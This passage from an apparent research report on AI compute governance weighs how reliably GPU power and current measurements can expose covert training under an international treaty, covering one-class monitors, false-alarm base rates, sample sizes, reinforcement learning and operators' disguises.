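Kimpson (November 2026) tested a site baseline in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using signals measured outside the chip. He found no earlier study that had done this. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 with a clamped coil like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used. The chip ran a language model with only 168 million parameters. The declared work was idling, prefill and decode. For testing, Kimpson also recorded ordinary training, disguised training and non-AI work.

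The detector is a one-class model, meaning Kimpson fitted it only to examples of declared work. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 features that ignore the overall strength of the current. A program called an isolation forest then built 500 decision trees from the declared windows. Each tree uses random features and random cut-off values to divide the windows into ever smaller groups, and it takes fewer cuts to separate an unusual window than one that resembles many others. The program applies the same cuts to each new window. If the window reaches the end of most trees after only a few cuts, it gets a high score, which indicates that it is unlike the declared work.

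Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the windows in separate recordings of decode and idling scored below it. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold, so that a single odd window would not trigger one.

On the test day, the declared inference contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes started, and the median delay for the rest was 3.0 seconds.

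The false-alarm result is limited because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The only alarm came during this idle time. There were no alarms during decode, but the test included only 28.5 minutes of it, so the true rate during decode could be as high as about six an hour. The test day had no declared prefill. Even at the idle rate of one alarm every 8.35 hours, inspectors would receive about 1,200 alarms an hour from 10,000 chips with one monitor each.

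A classifier that Kimpson fitted to labelled training on the same chip also detected all 188 episodes, so the one-class model's advantage was that it needed no examples of training. Classifiers fitted to recordings from elsewhere did worse. Kimpson rebuilt two such classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data, which also came from an H200. One misclassified only 2.4% of declared prefill as training but missed a disguised training run. The other, whose examples included disguised training, detected that run but classified all the prefill as training. Kimpson's version of their method reached 91% accuracy on their own recordings, against the 97% they reported, so differences in measurement may explain some of the errors. A reference made with the same probe on the same chip avoids such differences.

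An alarm from the one-class model shows only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and its scores couldn't distinguish that work from training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. This approach is workable if an agreement requires operators to declare everything they run. It would be much harder to use on a public cloud, where customers start unfamiliar programs all the time.

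### Incomplete and contaminated references

If an operator declares decode, prefill and idling but the inspectors record only decode, the monitor will flag an idle chip even though nobody has cheated. When Kimpson tested this case, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. The monitor was useless in this state, but the inspectors would know that something was wrong and could record the missing work.

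An incomplete reference can also fail without warning. Kimpson used one set of recordings to fit the model and another to set the threshold, so a workload can be missing from one set but present in the other. When only the threshold set included idling, the idle windows scored high and raised the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes but raised no false alarms, so inspectors could have thought it worked very well.

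They could catch this fault with a positive control, by running work they know to be training and checking that the monitor flags it. The properly built monitor flagged all the ordinary training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17% of it.

Contamination, where the reference includes training labelled as permitted work, is harder to discover. A contaminated monitor can classify training as normal without raising any more alarms on honest work. A positive control may reveal the problem, but in one test the contaminated monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing a disguised run completely. Inspectors therefore need controls that resemble the hidden training they are worried about. Choosing those controls requires some guessing about how an operator might cheat, even though fitting a one-class model does not.

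The inspectors must also establish what the machines are doing during the recording. Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that a power meter alone can't confirm that the declared work ran. Re-running part of the work and comparing the results could provide separate evidence. Scher and Thiergart would give inspectors access to the code, but acknowledge that it may be hard to confirm that the code inspectors see is the code that runs. Kimpson's experiment doesn't test either method, because he made the reference recordings himself and knew that the declared work had run.

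One visit probably wouldn't be enough. In a small additional test, Kimpson fitted a reference to samples from about four minutes of decode. That reference flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% of those from the rest of the same run. The main reference, which covered several days, was much more stable, flagging 0.6% of decode windows on the test day. But the scores for permitted and prohibited work were close. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a fairly small change in the software or hardware might matter.

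### What public traces can still contribute

Inspectors who record their own reference can use public traces to decide what to record, though they don't need the traces as examples of permitted work. A recording from a quiet evening might omit the long prompts or bursts of images that arrive the next afternoon. In Alibaba's request data, prompt lengths can change a lot within a day. Kimpson's model flagged all prefill when the reference lacked it, so a change in the balance between prefill and decode might also cause false alarms.

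Inspectors could make reference recordings while replaying published request logs on the operator's machines. The replay would have realistic bursts and prompt lengths without exposing any customer's text. However, the logs withhold the prompts, so the replay would have to use filler text, and inspectors would need to check that it produces signals similar to those from real traffic.

Public records also indicate how large a reference would have to be. Scher and Thiergart expect a few workloads to dominate, but the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied offers dozens of models, and 81 departments share Alibaba's ASI cluster. Kimpson tested three declared workloads and didn't measure how the difficulty grows with the number of workloads.

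Another use is to check whether a declared serving load is plausible. Baker and colleagues suggest a method of compute accounting that estimates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation here is the share of the chip's theoretical peak that goes to useful arithmetic. Suppose an operator declares that 2,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, processed 50 billion tokens in a day with a 70-billion-parameter model. This takes about 7 × 10²¹ operations, at roughly two per parameter for each token. At 20% utilisation, that work would fill about 9,700 of the 48,000 chip-hours available that day. Either the service ran at about 4% utilisation, or other work used the remaining 38,000 chip-hours.

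Published records can help an inspector judge which explanation is more likely. In ASI, online inference had a median compute utilisation of 6%, so an honest service might well run at 4%. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Alibaba measured how active the arithmetic units were, not how much useful work they did. Baker and colleagues would assume a high utilisation so that a cheating operator can't hide spare capacity. An honest operator with many idle chips would then fail the check, so they suggest helping such operators become more efficient.

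They propose estimating achievable utilisation from public and private data on similar workloads and clusters. However, Scher and Thiergart found little public data on large inference clusters when they tried to estimate how many tokens such clusters can process. An operator can also read the published logs and write a declaration that resembles them, so a plausibility check can expose a careless false declaration but can't confirm that a plausible one is true.

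## Whether the data are representative enough for a treaty

To act sensibly on a classifier's alarms, states need to know roughly how often the alarms are wrong. How well states can estimate this rate from published data depends on how well the data meet the four conditions for ground truth.

| Kind of evidence | Signal | Labels | Coverage | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request logs | None | Strong, since every entry is inference | Real demand, but no training and few details of the machines | Bursts of batch requests, without their power or traffic |
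| Job records | Averages, or readings every 15–20 seconds | Missing, or supplied by users | Many chips and job types, but not the largest pre-training runs | Much offline inference |
| Communication and execution traces | Timing of operations | Strong | Up to 128 GPUs, with little inference | Single timelines of prefill and decode |
| Operators' accounts | Power and traffic, as plots and averages | Credible for the cases shown | The largest clusters, chosen by their owners | Hardly any |
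| Test-machine recordings | Detailed power readings or counters | Strong | Mostly one to eight GPUs | Batch prefill and disguised training |
| Simulated signals | Whatever the builder models | Certain by construction | Limited by the builder's assumptions | Those the builder thinks of |
| Reference recordings at the inspected site | The verifier's own meter | As good as the supervision | One site, and so far one GPU | Those the operator declares |

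No kind of evidence does well on all four conditions. Combining different kinds is of limited help, because a reliable label from one machine doesn't apply to a realistic signal from another.

### Gaps that all the sources share

**Frontier pre-training.** Alibaba's ASI trace excludes the largest runs, and the Acme trace ends in August 2023. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the largest runs would have grown 64-fold in the three years after the Acme trace ended. The best-known power curve from a large training job covers only a few minutes and, as Vercellino and colleagues point out, shows power only on a relative scale.

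A recording of a declared frontier run would only partly fill this gap. Scher and Thiergart expect a state evading a ban to train covertly, perhaps by joining several data centres of about 5,000 chips each. Links between distant sites are slow, so the run would probably exchange gradients less often than an ordinary one, which could change its rhythm.

Serving a mixture-of-experts model across dozens or hundreds of closely linked chips produces some of the permitted traffic that most resembles training. DeepSeek's timelines show a few layers of this work but no power measurements, and ASI's records give the number of GPUs involved. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that today's frontier models can need more than the eight GPUs they had. To measure false alarms, someone building a detector would need power or packet recordings from such a service during both quiet and busy hours.

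Rahman and Tajdari didn't test AMD's or Huawei's GPUs, or the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Timelines of single forward passes exist for Huawei's chips, and ASI's job records use disguised names for the non-NVIDIA chip models.

**Labelled facility signals.** The company that owns a data centre's power meter often doesn't know what workloads the chips are running. Vercellino and colleagues explain that colocation companies, which lease data-centre space to other firms, often have limited information about individual racks and servers. Large cloud companies consider their loads sensitive, so they rarely disclose them.

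Recordings of small training runs are a poor substitute for recordings of large ones. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured training on a single A100, the chip drew about 370 watts, and the rhythm of training changed that by only a few watts because a lone chip never pauses to communicate with others. They plan to record training on many GPUs with an external meter but don't yet have the hardware.

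These gaps can occur together. An inspector might have to use a meter on the building's power feed to classify a service running across hundreds of Huawei chips. Separate recordings of large services, Huawei chips and building meters would not include that combination.

### Reinforcement learning

Even a classifier that identifies every computation correctly can fail on reinforcement learning, which combines inference and training. In one step of a typical run, the model generates answers to a batch of problems, and a program or another model scores them. The chips then compute gradients and update the weights, and the copies of the model that generate answers receive the new weights. Operators can alternate between generating and training on the same chips, or generate on one group of chips while another group trains.

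Suppose a training run uses the same chips for generation as for gradients and updates, and each ten-minute step spends eight minutes on generation and two on the rest. A classifier that labels each 30-second window by its computation would label 80% of the run as inference. If an agreement prohibits training runs above 2 million chip-hours and inspectors count only the windows labelled "training", a run of almost 10 million chip-hours could stay under the limit. If separate groups of chips did the two kinds of work, four-fifths of the chips might look like a busy inference service and the rest like a medium-sized training job.

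Inspectors might recognise a reinforcement learning run because the chips generating text keep receiving new weights, whereas an ordinary service can keep the same weights for weeks. They might also notice that these chips exchange little text with anyone outside. But testing how reliable these signs are requires labelled recordings. Rahman and Tajdari's training workloads include no reinforcement learning, and neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson, who studied a single H200, recorded any.

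Kimpson, Baker and Graham's detector searches for cycles between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. A ten-minute step repeats at about 0.0017 hertz, far below that range. The detector might still find a faster rhythm during the two minutes of training, but many of its five-minute recordings would contain only generation.

An agreement would also have to define which workloads count as training. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but say that agreements may later need to cover inference or post-training, the further training a model receives after pre-training. If generating answers can count as part of a training run, its label depends on whether the operator sends the answers to customers or uses them to update the model's weights, and a chip could draw the same power in both cases.

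### Thirty false alarms for five violators

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. Several papers now give one, but only from simulations or single chips. Rahman and Tajdari's rates cover the widest range of hardware and are based on GPU counters, including power.

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 sites, 5 of which run prohibited training. A classifier makes one decision about each site, and it performs as well as Rahman and Tajdari's did on their recordings, detecting 98.9% of training and flagging 3.06% of permitted work. On average, this gives:

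true alarms = 5 × 0.989 ≈ 4.9

false alarms = 995 × 0.0306 ≈ 30.4

Only about one alarm in seven is for a real violator, even though the classifier labels about 97% of sites correctly. Monitoring more sites makes the ratio worse. If small data centres can be combined for a large training run, as Scher and Thiergart fear, inspectors may have to monitor them too. With 10,000 sites and the same five violators, there would be about 306 false alarms.

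The calculation also assumes that honest sites do no training, although many proposals would permit small runs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out that their detector would also detect permitted fine-tuning, and that judging the size of a run takes a different kind of measurement. If a fifth of the 995 honest sites were fine-tuning when the inspectors measured them, and the classifier flagged 98.9% of those, false alarms would rise from 30 to about 221.

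Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability of training, so a regulator could change the balance between false alarms and misses by moving the alarm threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. To choose a threshold sensibly, the regulator would need to know both rates at real sites, but the recordings come from test machines.

### Rates per window and rates per site

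Rahman and Tajdari measured their error rates on 30-second windows. Without overlaps, one hour contains 120 windows. If inspectors treated any flagged window as an alarm and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at an honest site within an hour would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0306)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.976

Nearly every honest site would trigger a false alarm in the first hour. A better rule would flag a site only if more than half of its windows looked like training. An honest site would average fewer than 4 flagged windows out of 120, while a site that trained for the whole hour would average about 119. If errors were independent from one window to the next, this rule would almost never be wrong.

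Errors at the same site may not be independent. A false-alarm rate of 3.06% could arise if 97% of honest sites never caused a false alarm and the other 3% ran batch inference that the classifier always mistook for training. Inspectors who watched for a month would then flag the same 3% of honest sites every hour. Longer observation would not correct these errors, and tests on a few machines can't show how close real sites are to this case.

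Kimpson, Baker and Graham use a more careful method to combine windows. They compare each five-minute window with 5,000 simulated honest windows and compute p, roughly the share that score at least as high. They then convert p into a multiplier:

e = 1 / (2√p)

The test keeps a running product of the multipliers, starting at 1, and raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 multiplies the product by about 0.7. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 honest ones multiplies it by about 35, so two of these at the start raise an alarm. If the simulated honest windows are realistic and the errors are independent, at most one honest site in 1,000 will raise an alarm, however long the inspectors watch.

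The researchers tested this on simulated runs that varied the amount of work in each training step. Some of these runs were detectable in only 8–20% of windows, yet the combined test caught 68% of all runs within an hour and every run within six hours. With the most effective version of this disguise, the product didn't grow on average for 25 of the 200 runs, so observing more windows would not be expected to help the test catch them.

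Monitoring each chip separately creates a similar problem. Kimpson's monitor would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour across 10,000 GPUs if the alarms were independent, but that estimate is based on a single alarm in 8.8 GPU-hours. If alarms follow a Poisson process, the 95% confidence interval is about 30 to 6,300 an hour.

Here too, inspectors could combine the readings. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about three of the 10,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment, and independent errors would almost never trigger a rule that required 100 alarms at once. A training run on thousands of chips would easily exceed that threshold, but so might a software update that changed every chip's signal on the same afternoon.

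### How many independent examples a test needs

Suppose a classifier detects all n training runs in a test. If the runs are independent, the highest miss rate m that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

| Independent runs, all detected | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 runs without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the classifier misses one run, the 1% target requires 473 runs.

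Deciding what counts as an independent run is harder. Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes in his test. If they were independent, the miss rate would be at most about 1.6%. But they all came from one GPU running one small model on one day. They therefore provide only one example of how the monitor would perform across different GPUs, and one success is compatible with a miss rate as high as 95%.

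For a treaty, the best independent unit may be the operator, because runs by the same operator share chips, software and engineering habits. If inspectors test a classifier at three randomly chosen operators and it works at all three, it could still fail at 63% of operators, even if each one tested contributes a thousand runs.

In practice, runs at one company are partly similar. A common approximation divides the number of recordings by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number from each company and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 to 1. With 30 recordings from each of 10 companies and ρ = 0.3, the 300 recordings count as only about 31 independent ones. Even if the classifier detected all of them, its miss rate could still be roughly 9%.

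The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. To raise only about one false alarm in a round of 1,000 sites, a classifier would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Demonstrating that rate would require tests at 2,995 independent honest sites without a false alarm, about three times as many sites as the agreement covers.

### The case that imperfect data are enough

An imperfect classifier can still help inspectors choose which sites to visit. In the example with 1,000 sites, inspectors who followed up about 35 alarms would find 4.9 of the 5 violators on average, while 35 random visits would find fewer than 0.2. Even a classifier that detected only 70% of violators and flagged 10% of honest sites would lead inspectors to about seven times as many violators per visit as random selection. If a visit took one team two weeks, 35 visits would take about 70 team-weeks, which is manageable if sites are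 classified once a year.

False alarms are tolerable if they lead only to an inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the appropriate standard to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which aims to make tampering evident rather than impossible. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, so a state couldn't turn inspectors away after an alarm without violating the agreement.

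Physical constraints also make training hard to hide without slowing it down. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on seventeen models, and the disguises reduced the rate of training by 28% to 69%. A disguised run would therefore take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Even the smallest reduction exceeds the 20% slowdown that Scher and Thiergart give as an example of a tolerable one.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that a model trained under their most effective disguise needed 93% more training to learn the same amount. Tuning the training settings reduced the extra training only to 81%. If the lower figure held for large models, a run of 2 million chip-hours would need about 3.6 million when disguised. A longer run gives inspectors more time to notice it and informants more time to report it.

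*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* finds that energy measurements alone only loosely limit how much hidden computing is possible. Every operation uses some energy, but the operator controls the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which affect the energy per operation. The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work to measure how much energy it should use.

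Inspectors could also combine a classifier with other checks. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Suppose a second check had the same error rates as the classifier and its errors were independent of the classifier's. If inspectors acted only when both raised an alarm, they would still catch about 4.9 of the 5 violators, and false alarms would fall from 30 to 0.9.

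Rahman and Tajdari give an example of one measurement making up for a weakness in another. Some disguises meant to mislead the GPU's counters made the rest of a desktop computer work harder. A smart plug at the wall showed the computer drawing 180–230 watts more than its GPU reported, compared with 68–80 watts more during ordinary AI and scientific work.

Independence between layers is still an assumption, because batch inference with a training-like rhythm could mislead a power meter and a network tap at the same time. Baker and colleagues also warn that operators will probably be able to circumvent the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how loyal the people involved are.

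### The case against

Inspections can correct false alarms but not misses, because nobody visits a site where the classifier raised no alarm. A state that stops its own training because it trusts the agreement relies on the absence of alarms, so it needs good evidence that the miss rate is low. The published data are particularly weak on this point because they include so few independent examples of large training runs.

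An operator who wants to cheat can also look for the disguise that the classifier is worst at detecting. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, leaving each one out of the classifier's training in turn. Detection of the omitted family averaged 92% but fell below 50% for the hardest one. A state needs only one disguise that works, so the average is a poor measure of how well the classifier would perform against a determined adversary.

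In those tests, the classifier detected every disguise once it had been retrained on examples of it. But in a laboratory, the attacker hands over the examples after each round. A government that had found a successful disguise would keep it secret, so the verifier might never get a recording to train on.

The operator could also exploit false alarms by running permitted batch jobs that look like training. After several fruitless visits, inspectors might begin to discount alarms from that site. They would then be less likely to act when the classifier flagged a prohibited run.

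The sample-size formula also assumes that the test examples are drawn at random from the sites the agreement covers. But companies choose what to publish, and researchers record what they can afford to run. More recordings from the companies that already publish would make the estimate more precise for those companies but would not make it representative of the others.

Error rates also change over time. Kimpson's monitor flagged 9% of idle windows on the day he used to set its threshold, but only 0.1% of those from the day before. The references he built from a few minutes of decode fitted other days poorly. Over longer periods, operators change the work. In ASI, the average number of GPUs in services that separate prefill from decode grew 3.7-fold in six months. The operator of a large GB200 cluster has already removed the power pulses that a detector might look for.

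Collecting a large enough test set could take so long that the early data become outdated. If inspectors recorded 20 independent large training runs a year, they would need 15 years to reach 299, and by then most operators would have replaced the chips used in the early runs.
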